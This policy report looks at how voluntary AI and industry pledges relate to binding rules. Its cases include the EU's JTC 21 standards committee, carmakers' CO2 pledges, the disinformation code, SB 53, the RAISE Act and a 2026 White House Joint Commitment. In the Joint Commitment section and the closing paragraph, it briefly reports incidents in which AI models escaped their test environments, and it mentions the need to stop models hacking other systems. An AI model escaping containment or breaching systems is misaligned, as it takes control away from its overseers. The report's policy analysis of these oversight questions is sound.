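JTC 21 also adopts standards from ISO and IEC, the main global standards bodies, as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. Companies that help write those standards therefore get an earlier chance to shape the European ones. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO and IEC texts, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Seven of the international standards had a named editor, and six of those editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. Groups that represent consumers and workers in CEN and CENELEC have no automatic right to join the work at ISO and IEC.

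But companies cannot count on this route, as a dispute over quality management showed. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. A Microsoft employee edited it and also served as JTC 21's editor on the same subject. An expert who sat on both committees said that large US technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use it. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, partly because ISO treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and rights.

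Suppose a bank's credit software wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a year, and fixing it would cost the bank more than the business it loses. The bank can reasonably leave the software alone if "risk" means risk to the bank, but it has to act if "risk" means risk to the applicants. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. Companies had a finished text and a well-placed editor but still did not get what they wanted, probably because the Commission had the power to refuse citation.

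### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. For its study, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others linked to it in colleagues' posts or conference profiles. It found 143 people and sorted them by employer.

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
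| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society organisations | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The campaigners concluded that corporate interests held 55 per cent of the places, which is true only if every consultant counts as corporate. They had some reason to count consultants that way. Consultants don't have to disclose who pays them, and sources said that large companies hire them to gain a voice in countries where the companies have no office. But some consultants may work for governments or small firms.

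The sample is also incomplete. The Commission told the campaigners that more than 200 experts were involved, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at over 300, so the study may have found fewer than half of them. Some groups may also be more likely than others to mention their membership online. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think so, but a consultant, unlike a civil servant, can attract clients by mentioning the committee on LinkedIn.

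A survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, launched in March 2025, seems to contradict the study. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the survey showed civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Two months before the survey began, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The survey and the study may be compatible, because if all 24 consultants in the study's sample had described themselves as independent, companies would have 38 per cent of the places and everyone else 62 per cent. The survey results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check how consultants were classified.

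Organisations other than companies also lead some of the committee's work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness.

Companies also don't all want the same thing. More than half of the company employees in the sample worked for European firms. Most of these firms had only one employee in the sample, while Microsoft and IBM had four each. Small firms may have to follow standards that larger competitors had the staff to help write. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, focusing particularly on how start-ups and smaller firms were dealing with the planned standards.

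### Signatories and non-signatories

Corporate Europe Observatory found current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google on JTC 21. All four companies later signed the Code, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google had signed the Pact at its launch. But Meta, which signed neither, belonged to the UK's national AI committee, so refusing both did not exclude it from the standards system. OpenAI signed both, and the study lists nobody from OpenAI. This is weak evidence that OpenAI was absent, because the sample is missing so many members, but it does not support the idea that signing secures a seat.

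The best-documented corporate involvement also began too early for the pledges to have caused it. Microsoft co-hosted a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024, seven months before the Pact's launch, and one of its employees had edited ISO/IEC 42001 before that. Any overlap between signatories and committee members therefore probably reflects which firms chose to sign rather than any effect of signing.

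### Why the standards are late

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some participants suspected large technology companies of causing such delays deliberately because the companies preferred to keep the work at the global level. That motive was plausible, but the participants had no document showing intent.

The standards were also hard to write. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail, and with how they fitted together. Experts with opposing interests had to agree on each text, and they had no earlier harmonised standards on fundamental rights to copy.

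In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures so that the key standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Limiting the group to active experts saved time, but it favoured organisations that could already afford to take part over, for example, a charity that had just found money for an expert.

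The quality management standard, EN 18286, was ready first. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). On 19 October the Commission announced that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, the first such citation for high-risk AI (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026)). The standards bodies' original deadline had passed more than thirteen months earlier. Also in October, the Commission proposed changes to the whole European standards system, aimed at making it faster and more representative of smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

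### From the Code to a standard

JTC 21 is writing standards in response to a request about high-risk systems, so they do not cover the duties of GPAI providers. A harmonised standard for GPAI models would need a request based on Articles 53 and 55. Its drafters would need a starting text, and the Code is the obvious candidate because it already covers those duties and many providers have organised their work around it. One participant in the standards work told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code was "standards-light" and would "set the tone" for later GPAI rules.

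If a standard copied the Code's wording, that wording would gain the presumption of compliance that the Code lacks. For example, if a cited standard repeated the Code's 20 business days for most external evaluations, a regulator would have to start by presuming that 20 days was enough. Any provider that followed the standard would benefit, including Meta.

Concessions that companies won in 2025 could therefore become more valuable. The chairs deleted a check on the copyright status of other parties' datasets from the Copyright chapter, so a standard based on that chapter might give providers a presumption of compliance even if they never did the check.

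However, the drafters would have to rewrite much of the Code first. The Commission's checklist for standards requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The Code's "appropriate" safeguards and risk limits that firms set themselves would probably not meet those requirements. A standard might instead have to name the attacks a model must withstand and the attack success rate at which the model fails.

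The checklist also says that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. A strict reading could exclude the Code's rules on who inside a company manages risk. But the Commission has now cited a standard on quality management, which is largely about how a company organises its work, so it may not read this criterion strictly.

Rewriting would reopen arguments that the Code had settled. A company that failed to get rid of external evaluation in 2025 could try again through the national bodies, whether or not it had signed the Code. Signatories would have one advantage in knowing from experience which measures worked and from the Taskforce how the AI Office interprets them. A university that had tested models for several signatories might know as much about which measures worked, but not about how the AI Office interprets them.

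### What engineers can and cannot settle

The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that turning legal duties into specifications takes technical expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Its demand for reproducible tests supports the first point, because an engineer who has tested credit-scoring software can often tell whether two laboratories would get the same result from a proposed bias test, and few lawyers could. Davenport's request for help suggests that the committee needed more of this knowledge.

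But engineers cannot work out from test results how much bias is acceptable. Suppose a recruitment program shortlists 20 per cent of the men who apply and 17 per cent of equally qualified women. A good test can measure that gap precisely, but how large a gap a standard should allow is a question about equality, and the company that sells the program has a financial interest in the answer. According to the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, whom Corporate Europe Observatory cites, the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as the flammability of toys.

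*Standardised bias?* describes the dilemma that some commentators see here. Standards bodies can answer such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek a consensus among opposed interests, which may not exist. They can also avoid the question by prescribing a procedure instead of a result. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time of the study, said that standards bodies tend to do this and that it can make an outcome harder to enforce. Under such a standard, the recruitment company could carry out every required check for bias and still sell a program with a three-point gap.

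One remedy is to give more money to the four organisations that the EU already funds to represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms in standards work. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year on average, which has to cover every subject from toys to machinery as well as AI. ETUC, which represents workers, receives €366,000 of this. More money would let the organisations send more experts to the working groups, where they can influence a draft. They still would not have a vote, because only the national bodies do.

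Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted more openness, and in July 2025 it complained to the Ombudsman. It asked for public minutes, a list of experts' affiliations, disclosure of consultants' clients, and rules on balance and conflicts of interest like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that such conflict rules would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their expertise. It also said that it did not hold the experts' affiliations and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. The loss of expertise is a good argument against the conflict rules, but it is not a reason to withhold a list of the experts' employers, which would also reveal none of the text that CEN and CENELEC sell.

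The EU's Court of Justice has required public access to approved harmonised standards but has not ruled on minutes or lists of participants, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration because the Commission monitors the standards bodies and reviews their work properly before approving it. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open. If they published members' employers, researchers could check whether companies that signed the Pact or the Code send more people to JTC 21 than similar companies that did not.

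## What happened after other pledges

The EU's AI schemes are too recent to show what usually happens to a pledge. Older pledges, and some from the United States, have had more time to become law or substitute for it.

### Carmakers and carbon dioxide

In July 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than in 1995. Its members included Volkswagen, BMW, Fiat and Renault. Japanese and Korean associations made similar promises for 2009, so nearly every large carmaker selling in Europe took part. The European Commission accepted the promise but said it would consider legislation if the industry failed to keep it.

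The industry met its interim target for 2003 but missed the final one. Average CO2 emissions from new cars in the EU fell from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to about 154 in 2008, roughly 70 per cent of the promised cut. The pledge covered ACEA's members as a group and set no targets for individual companies, so a maker of heavy cars could leave the reductions to makers of small ones.

The Commission announced in February 2007 that it would propose a law, and the EU adopted it in April 2009. The regulation kept the pledge's basic measure, average grams per kilometre across new cars, but lowered the limit to 130 and gave each manufacturer its own target. It also introduced fines, under which a manufacturer that exceeded its target by four grams in 2015 would have owed €140 for every car it sold.

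The law was stricter than the pledge, but it did not apply in full until 2015, seven years after the pledge's deadline. Carmakers had more than a decade without a binding limit. The pledge may have delayed the law, although governments might not have agreed on one in 1998 even without the pledge.

Almost every company signed, so nobody can say whether signing helped. But the regulation that followed did not treat all signers the same. It allowed heavier cars to emit more, so a manufacturer whose cars weighed 200 kilograms more than the reference weight could emit about nine grams more. Germany, with its large premium manufacturers, wanted a generous allowance for weight, while France and Italy, whose companies sold smaller cars, wanted a tighter one. BMW and Fiat had both signed up through ACEA, so their governments' positions probably affected their limits more than signing did.

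### Online platforms and disinformation

Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The companies' promises included labeling political advertising, closing fake accounts and helping researchers study disinformation. A group of journalists, academics and others advising the European Commission complained that the code had no measurable objectives. In its 2020 assessment, the Commission also found that companies applied the code unevenly and that officials lacked good indicators of whether it worked.

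The platforms had no numerical target that anyone could check, like the one carmakers had missed, so the argument for stronger rules rested on gaps in the platforms' reporting. The Commission told them what a better code should contain, and in June 2022, 34 organisations signed a much longer version with 44 commitments. Each signatory could choose the commitments it considered relevant to its services.

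By then the EU had agreed on the Digital Services Act, which applies to the largest platforms whether or not they sign a code. It requires them to assess and reduce risks to society, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data. The last two duties resemble promises in the code. The Act does not ban disinformation as such, but the Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act's rules.

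Twitter left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023, three months before the Digital Services Act's duties began for the largest platforms. Leaving did not exempt it from any of those duties. That December, the European Commission opened its first formal proceedings under the Act against the company, by then called X. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers.

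On the day of that fine, the Commission closed a case about TikTok's advertising archive without fining the company. TikTok had stayed in the code, but it had also offered binding changes to its archive, while X was contesting the Commission's findings. A company that cooperates with regulators is more likely both to stay in a code and to settle a case, so TikTok's treatment may not have been a reward for signing. Signing also had not stopped the Commission from provisionally finding, two months earlier, that TikTok and Meta, another signatory, had made it too hard for researchers to get data.

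In July 2025 the disinformation code became a formal code of conduct under the Act. Independent auditors now check whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they signed. Google had already told the Commission in January that it would withdraw from the fact-checking commitments. Platforms could still choose their commitments, so the prospect of audits gave them a reason to choose fewer.

### The White House commitments of 2023

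Companies were already meeting with officials before they made the first prominent AI pledge in the United States. President Biden and his vice-president met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and the companies then asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity, which the White House hosted. In July, the White House announced that these four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, had made a set of safety promises. The announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, mentions both meetings.

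Signing committed the companies to little at first. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the promises about particular AI systems covered only models more powerful than the best then available. A news story in AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted that the promises also called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Some promises were too broad for any regulator to check. One, as summarized in Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), was to develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

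The administration was already preparing an executive order and said it would seek bipartisan legislation, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Biden signed the order that October. It required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. This made part of the pledge mandatory for any company above that threshold, whether or not it had signed.

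Congress passed no matching law, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The voluntary promises remained in place, but Wang and colleagues' scores showed that companies had kept only about half of them by the end of 2024.

### California and New York

The clearest case of legislators copying company pledges is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. In the law's findings, the legislature said that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. Because the legislature acknowledged building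 on voluntary practice, SB 53 is better evidence of copying than a law that merely resembles the pledges.

The table compares promises that companies made to the White House or at Seoul with the corresponding parts of SB 53.

| Company promise | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Set thresholds for severe risk | Describe the thresholds; the company chooses them |
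| Protect model weights | Describe the security measures |
| Use outside evaluators | Disclose how far outsiders took part; no duty to use them |
| Hold back a model whose risk is intolerable | No ban on release |
| Share safety information with governments | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

The most demanding promise, to hold back a dangerous model, is the one California did not turn into a direct duty. A company that writes this promise into its framework must keep it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and its newest model can. Releasing the model would break the law while that promise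 stands. If the company first rewrites the promise and explains why, it may be able to release the same model legally.

California had considered a stricter law, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire an outside auditor every year, and it would have allowed the state to sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after some amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended an approach based largely on transparency. Company frameworks gave legislators a ready model for such a law, and Newsom was willing to sign it.

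New York made similar changes within a single bill. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The agreed changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and added an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

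Signing a pledge did not predict whether a company would support a law with the same content. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Of the four, only Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, saying that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did. Industry associations representing several of the others lobbied against the bill. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. In New York, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final RAISE Act, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored it.

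OpenAI tried to get legal credit in California for signing the European Code. In August 2025, a month after the Code came out, it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 lets the state accept federal rules as a substitute for its own incident reporting, but it gives developers no credit for signing the Code.

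Both state laws apply to companies based on computing power and revenue, and almost every company large enough to qualify had signed one of the earlier pledges, so there is again no real group of non-signers for comparison. Companies that already had detailed frameworks probably benefited most, because they had little new to write. As with the Code, that advantage came from doing the work early rather than from signing a pledge.

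### The Joint Commitment of 2026

At the federal level, companies wrote a pledge and no law has followed. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he had ordered agencies that day to adopt for AI.

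*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. A company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them. The signatories made these promises in response to a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped from their test environments.

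The idea for the pledge came from a signatory. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that it grew out of a conversation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had at a state dinner the week before, where he sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, and Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. The heads of most signatory companies therefore had days at most to comment, while the EU's Code took more than nine months and four drafts.

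Meta had refused the AI Pact and the Code. Its role in Washington suggests that it objected to those particular texts, or to European regulation, rather than to pledges in general. Microsoft and Amazon did the reverse, signing both European schemes but not the Joint Commitment, though both attended the White House lunch.

On auditing, the Joint Commitment goes further than SB 53, which only requires companies to disclose any use of outside evaluators. Google, Meta and OpenAI promised an outside check that SB 1047, a bill they had opposed two years earlier, would have required. They had other objections to that bill, such as the threat of lawsuits, so the promise does not prove that they changed their minds. A company that promises an audit also keeps control over much that a law would settle, including what happens if the audit goes badly.

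In December the signatories agreed on dates in a meeting with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company will hire an auditor, form its internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold its first board review by then. The dates are voluntary, and none applies to the auditors' findings, so a company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, however long the audit takes.

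Signing gave the companies access through that meeting. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they may shape what the administration comes to regard as normal. Microsoft and Amazon have many other contacts in Washington, but they were not among the six companies that settled the first deadlines.

The pledge's text says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Basu (2026) argues in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the pledge makes self-regulation Washington's formal response to the safety failures. Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short and said that Congress would stay involved, according to Gold and Talcott (2026) in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, but no penalties followed. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

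The pledge is probably not the reason there is no federal law. Duball reports that Trump already opposed legislation and Congress was at an impasse. Johnson said that agreement had been "elusive" and that a House task force's earlier proposals were out of date. A better test will come if Congress gets close to passing a bill. If members who would otherwise have voted for it then cite the Joint Commitment as a reason to wait, the pledge will have pre-empted regulation as the theory predicts.

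Outside observers disagree about whether such a substitute is enough. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the commitment as a path to a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but with open questions. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Even two signatories, Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, played down the commitment, calling it a start.

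### Labels for AI-generated content

The EU's code on marking and labelling AI-generated content came after the law, whereas pledges usually come first. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them, and organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them. The code, published in June 2026, explains how to do both. Xinhua reported on 31 July that more than 180 organisations had signed it, compared with 21 full signatories of the GPAI Code. The duties began to apply on 2 August.

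Part of the difference is that many more organisations can sign. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* lists companies that build generative AI, companies that use it professionally, and firms that sell watermarking or detection tools. A newspaper could sign the section on disclosing deepfakes without having built a model.

The promised benefits are much the same as for the GPAI Code, but they are more useful here because national authorities enforce much of Article 50. According to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the benefits apply wherever in the EU a signatory is based. Without them, a company operating in twenty countries could have to justify its watermark to several regulators.

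All of this depends on a favourable assessment of the code, because the signatures are conditional on it. Signatories also have less choice over their commitments than platforms had under the disinformation code. They can sign one section or both, but must accept every commitment in any section they sign.

The largest concession on timing applies whether or not a provider signs. The AI Omnibus gives providers four extra months, until 2 December, to mark the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. Signing does not give providers extra time for systems launched later.

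### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and the countries included France and Canada. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing for their models, but did not agree on a common limit on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

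It is too early to tell whether any rule will follow. France, Finland and the Netherlands already apply the AI Act, so the Call could matter there mainly when the AI Office reviews its Code. If the next version requires firms to maintain a shutdown mechanism, its drafters' notes may show whether the idea came from the Call. Canada could make more use of the text, since its last comprehensive AI bill died in Parliament in January 2025. In both the EU and Canada, the comparison between signers and non-signers will be unusually good, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Google, a direct competitor, did not.

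### Why some pledges became law

The table sorts the cases by what followed. Two do not fit any of the three main outcomes.

| Outcome | Pledge | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copied into law | Company safety frameworks, including those promised at Seoul | SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both 2025 |
| Replaced by stricter law | Carmakers' promise, 1998 | EU regulation, 2009 |
| Replaced by stricter law | Disinformation code, 2018 | Digital Services Act, 2022, with the revised code attached |
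| In place of law | White House commitments, 2023 | An executive order, revoked in 2025; no federal statute |
| In place of law so far | Joint Commitment, 2026 | None |
| Law came first | Labelling code, 2026 | Article 50 of the AI Act |
| Not yet known | Paris Call, 2026 | None yet |

The most important difference is whether a legislature was willing and able to act. California and Congress could both examine the same frameworks from the same companies, but only California made them compulsory, so neither the content of the promises nor the companies' record of keeping them can explain the difference. The European Commission warned carmakers in 1998 that a law might follow, and the member states and Parliament eventually passed one. In Washington in 2026, the president who announced the pledge was also the main opponent of legislation.

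A missed target affects how strict the law is once legislators decide to act. Carmakers had failed by a margin everyone could see, so it was hard to argue for another round of voluntary pledges. Regulators then added individual targets and fines, which the pledge had lacked. AI safety frameworks had no common target, so California's legislators could complain that some companies disclosed too little, but not that any had exceeded an agreed limit. The law they passed mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own limits.

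However, a failed pledge leads to binding rules only if the legislature is willing to pass them. The escapes of 2026 were more alarming than carmakers missing their emissions target by 14 grams per kilometre, but Washington responded with another pledge.
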